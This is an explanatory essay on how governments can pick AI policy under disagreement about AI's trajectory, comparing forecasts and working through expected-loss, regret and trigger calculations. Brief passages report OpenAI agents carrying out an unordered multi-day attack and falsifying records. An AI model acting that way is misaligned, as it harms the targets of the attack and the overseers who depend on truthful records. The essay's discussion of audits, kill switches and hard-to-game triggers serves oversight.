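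## How can a government act without knowing which view is right?

Governments already borrow from all three views, mostly in response to lobbying, elections and accidents. To choose more deliberately, a government would need a rough idea of how likely each view is to be right, and how bad the consequences of each policy would be if the view behind it were wrong.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

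The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

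The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree before 2100, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065.

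Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect something similar much sooner. In November 2025, they gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper.

Metaculus asks about two weaker milestones. Its *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* describes "weakly general" AI as a single system that handles several unlike tasks, rather than a collection of specialised programs. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the criteria, "general" AI must pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's), show robotic skills, and do well on academic questions and programming problems. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus showed median forecasts of September 2027 for the weaker system and November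 2030 for the stronger one. Other readings from that summer were about one and two years later, so these dates are approximate.

| Who is forecasting | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
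| Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | AI that matches the best people at virtually everything | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system that passes four kinds of test | November 2030, or October 2032 in another reading |

Metaculus is hard to compare with the others because a system could pass all the tests in its definition and still be unable to do most jobs. Differing definitions don't explain the gap between the experts and the *AI 2027* team, though. The team's definition is at least as demanding as the institute's, yet its dates are 15 to 20 years earlier.

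The AI Futures Project has also forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. A later update from the AI Futures Project made their forecasts slightly earlier and explained one simple method. It starts from uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

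5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The method's result depends far more on the trend continuing than on the starting point. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, the method would still give less than four years. But people on the other side doubt that the trend will continue. The project also forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that plans to slow AI down can't treat the forecasts as predictions of what will happen under its own policy.

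The experts may be underestimating how fast capabilities will improve. In the same spring survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. But doing longer software tasks is a small part of outperforming professionals in every occupation, so this error is only modest evidence that the 2050 forecast is too late.

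A government that chose one expert to trust would still face uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Even if experts agreed about how capable AI will become, they would still disagree about much of its economic effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts about the American economy and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to it. Only 5.2 percent of the variance came from disagreement about AI capabilities, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Two economists who both expect extremely capable AI by 2030 may still expect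 very different levels of growth and unemployment.

### Why does the disagreement last?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where people's arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to break what guests said in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two people settled everything else.

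On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect and 26 percent were about forecasts. Current facts made up nearly 39 percent of what the speakers talked about, but 19 percent of the root disagreements. Only 11 percent of these disagreements were about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but that sample was too small to be sure.

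This is encouraging, because new evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change someone's values. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts can become conflicts of identity. Their study has limits. Two human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but this is better evidence that the models captured what speakers meant than that they classified the disagreements correctly. The study also sorts people into optimists and pessimists, which can't separate someone who thinks AI is a mirage from someone who thinks it is a normal technology.

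Values also matter again when the discussion moves from risk to policy. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about whether new jobs will appear without government help, which is a question of cause and effect. But they also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms, and nobody can settle that with employment statistics.

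Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe each side's worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. For example, in an exchange with them, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become as good as possible at forecasting, so AI could easily be much better. But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people who use AI themselves, so evidence about the unaided human brain, which matters a great deal to him, hardly matters to them.

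They add that the two sides disagree even about things anyone can observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. This seems to conflict with the podcast study, which found relatively little disagreement about current facts. One possible explanation is that podcast guests talk more about what AI can do than about adoption statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, because each worldview is a bundle of connected claims. This is a good reason not to average the two forecasts. A government can instead act like a doctor who can't tell whether an infection is bacterial or viral. She considers how likely each one is and chooses a treatment that will do reasonably well either way.

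### What do the two sides agree on?

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a two-day workshop where several of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in that case. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both could be true, because a system can do well on average and still occasionally make a mistake that no travel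 agent would make.

The practical agreements are more useful to a government. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want controls that don't depend on it. They oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can accelerate as much as the others expect.

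The statement is already out of date on one point. Both sides wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on an attack that nobody had ordered, though they were far from strong AGI. The attack makes the two sides' agreement about controls more important, but weakens the assumption that danger will come only after a clear change in the nature of AI.

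The statement is also an agreement between only two of the three views, since nobody from the mirage side signed it. Critics on that side also support audits and incident reports, but many would object to the statement's claim that spreading AI through the economy is generally good.

### A worked example

A government can compare policies by estimating the loss from each policy if each view were right. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units. They include the harm a policy fails to prevent and the cost of the policy. Suppose the government gives the mirage view a probability of 0.2, the normal-technology view 0.7 and the autonomous-power view 0.1.

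| Policy | Loss if AI is a mirage | Loss if AI is normal | Loss if AI becomes an autonomous power | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | 0 | 10 | 100 | 17 | 80 |
| Resilience | 3 | 2 | 60 | 8 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

The expected loss is the average of the three losses, weighted by probability. For resilience it is:

0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 8

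This is the lowest of the three, so a government that wants to minimise its expected loss should choose resilience.

A government can also choose without using probabilities, which may be little more than guesses, by minimising its largest regret. Regret is how much more a policy loses than the best policy for that case. If AI becomes an autonomous power, strict limits are the best policy, with a loss of 20, while existing law has a regret of 80 and resilience a regret of 40. The largest regret for strict limits is 18, in the normal case, where they lose 20 and resilience loses only 2. A government following this rule should therefore choose strict limits.

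Now suppose that strict limits do more harm than the government thought and lose 50 in the normal case, perhaps because they delay new medicines. Their largest regret rises to 48, and resilience is the best choice under both rules, even though nobody has changed their mind about how likely autonomous AI is.

People who seem to be arguing about probabilities in AI policy may therefore disagree about how much harm each policy would do, or about which decision rule to use. In the original example, strict limits have the lower expected loss only if the probability of autonomous AI is above about 29 percent, assuming the other two views keep their relative odds. If the loss from strict limits in the normal case is 50, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Two officials who both put the probability at 40 percent would vote differently if one used the original figure for the harm from delay and the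 other used 50.

The size of the worst loss matters even more. Someone who fears extinction might put the loss from resilience in the autonomous case at 6,000 instead of 60. Strict limits then have the lower expected loss at any probability above about 0.3 percent. But a probability that small is very hard to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe could happen without autonomous AI, so these figures can't simply replace the 0.1 in the example. But they show that estimates of rare disasters can differ twelvefold depending on how fast AI is assumed to progress.

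The expected loss rule can make a guess about probabilities look precise. The regret rule ignores how likely each view is, so it would recommend strict limits even if the chance of autonomous AI were one in a million. A government might reasonably use expected loss for harms it can repair and give regret more weight where a mistake would be permanent.

The example also assumes that strict limits would work. If they had only a 50 percent chance of working, and failure led to the same loss as resilience in the autonomous case, their average loss in that case would be 40 instead of 20. The threshold would then rise from 29 to about 45 percent. A single loss figure also doesn't show who suffers the loss, such as a patient waiting for a drug or a family that a faulty benefits system accuses of fraud.

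### What is worth doing under every view?

Resilience does well in the example because it costs little even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The same is true of much of what the two sides agreed on in their joint statement. An independent audit, for example, is useful under all three views and costs a small fraction of what a frontier company spends on computing.

Such measures also help the government learn which view is right. If it knew for certain before choosing, it would rely on existing law in the mirage case, resilience in the normal case and strict limits in the autonomous case. Its expected loss would fall from 8 to 3.4 (0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 20), so perfect knowledge would be worth 4.6 units. Real audits and surveys provide much less than that, but they can be worth paying for even if they prevent no harm directly.

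Government expertise is valuable for the same reason. In a May 2025 debate, which the blogger dkalish recounts in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland and Kapoor agreed that governments should require more transparency about what models can do and prepare for disruptions such as sudden job losses. They agreed even though Lifland expects people's role in checking AI systems to be brief, while Kapoor expects it to last.

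Not every popular measure works under all three views. Karger, Kuusela and their colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if AI takes over only some tasks, but it would do little for workers if AI could learn each new job faster than they could, the case that most worries people who hold the autonomous-power view.

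Measures that everyone accepts may also be too weak. In the example, resilience loses 60 if AI becomes an autonomous power, three times as much as strict limits. The AI Futures Project argues that a risk should not be set aside for seeming speculative or not immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that a government has to start somewhere. They expect even the relatively easy measures to be a huge challenge in practice, and see little hope for radical measures if the easier ones fail.

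### Can policy wait for evidence?

A government could start by building resilience and write stricter rules into law now, to take effect only if certain evidence appears. Makrehchi suggests several tests for whether AI has stopped behaving like earlier technologies, including whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight and whether simple trends still predict how well models perform. For the extreme cases, he proposes precautions such as capability thresholds, staged deployment and kill switches.

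Narayanan and Kapoor similarly plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They consider that level of ability necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so they think an alarm should prompt a closer look at how people are using AI. A government more worried about loss of control might want the same alarm to trigger immediate restrictions on AI.

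A trigger has to be accurate as well as early. In the example, switching from resilience to strict limits in time saves 40 units if AI is becoming an autonomous power. A false alarm costs 18 units if AI is normal and 12 if it is a mirage. Suppose the trigger works in time in 80 percent of the autonomous cases and goes off falsely in 10 percent of the others:

8 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 40) + 0.1 × (0.7 × 18 + 0.2 × 12) = 6.3

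This is better than resilience alone, which loses 8. With these numbers, the trigger is worth having only if a timely true alarm is at least 3.75 times as likely as a false one. If people thought autonomous AI was less than 10 percent likely, the trigger would have to be more accurate.

#### The alarm may come too late

Suppose a law brought in stricter rules once AI made a leading company's engineers five times as fast. By Kokotajlo's estimates, the company would reach the Automated Coder about 11 months later. The EU's rules for recruitment software will start more than three years after the EU adopted them. A legislature that began drafting only when the engineers reached that speed would therefore almost certainly be too late, so it would have to pass the law, train the inspectors and settle the court challenges beforehand.

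Waiting for visible harm would usually be slower still. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035, so a law triggered by such an event would probably not have taken effect by then. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a much larger one. The attack on Hugging Face is a mildly encouraging precedent, because it led companies to pause some of their work even though the damage was small.

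#### Companies may game it

A company that would lose money if a trigger were met has a reason to choose easy tests, delay publishing results or keep its best model for internal use. Honest measurements can also differ. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about fourfold, twice Kokotajlo's median. With a five-month doubling time, a company at fourfold would reach a fivefold trigger in about two months, while a company at twofold would take ten. Anyone who wanted to delay the stricter rules could credibly defend the lower figure.

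Gaming can also work the other way. A company that already meets the stricter rules might welcome an early alarm because the rules would burden its rivals, and one looking for investors might exaggerate what its model can do. AI systems could also distort the evidence by falsifying records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

A carefully worded trigger can still fail to cover the event it was meant for. The institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

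A government can reduce these problems by using several indicators that are hard to manipulate at the same time. Outside evaluators could measure uplift, officials could inspect records of computing use, and companies could face penalties for concealing an incident. Any one indicator might prompt an investigation, but restrictions would require either two or three indicators to agree or a regulator's decision that a court could review. Requiring more indicators to agree makes a false alarm less likely but a late alarm more likely. The right number therefore depends on how harmful each error would be, which is also disputed in the choice between resilience and strict limits.

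Triggers can also loosen rules. Restrictions could expire after two years unless the regulator showed that the danger remained, which would matter most to people who fear that emergency powers will become permanent. Subsidies for AI in public services could end if independent trials found no benefit, a provision that would matter most to people who suspect that the government is paying for a mirage.
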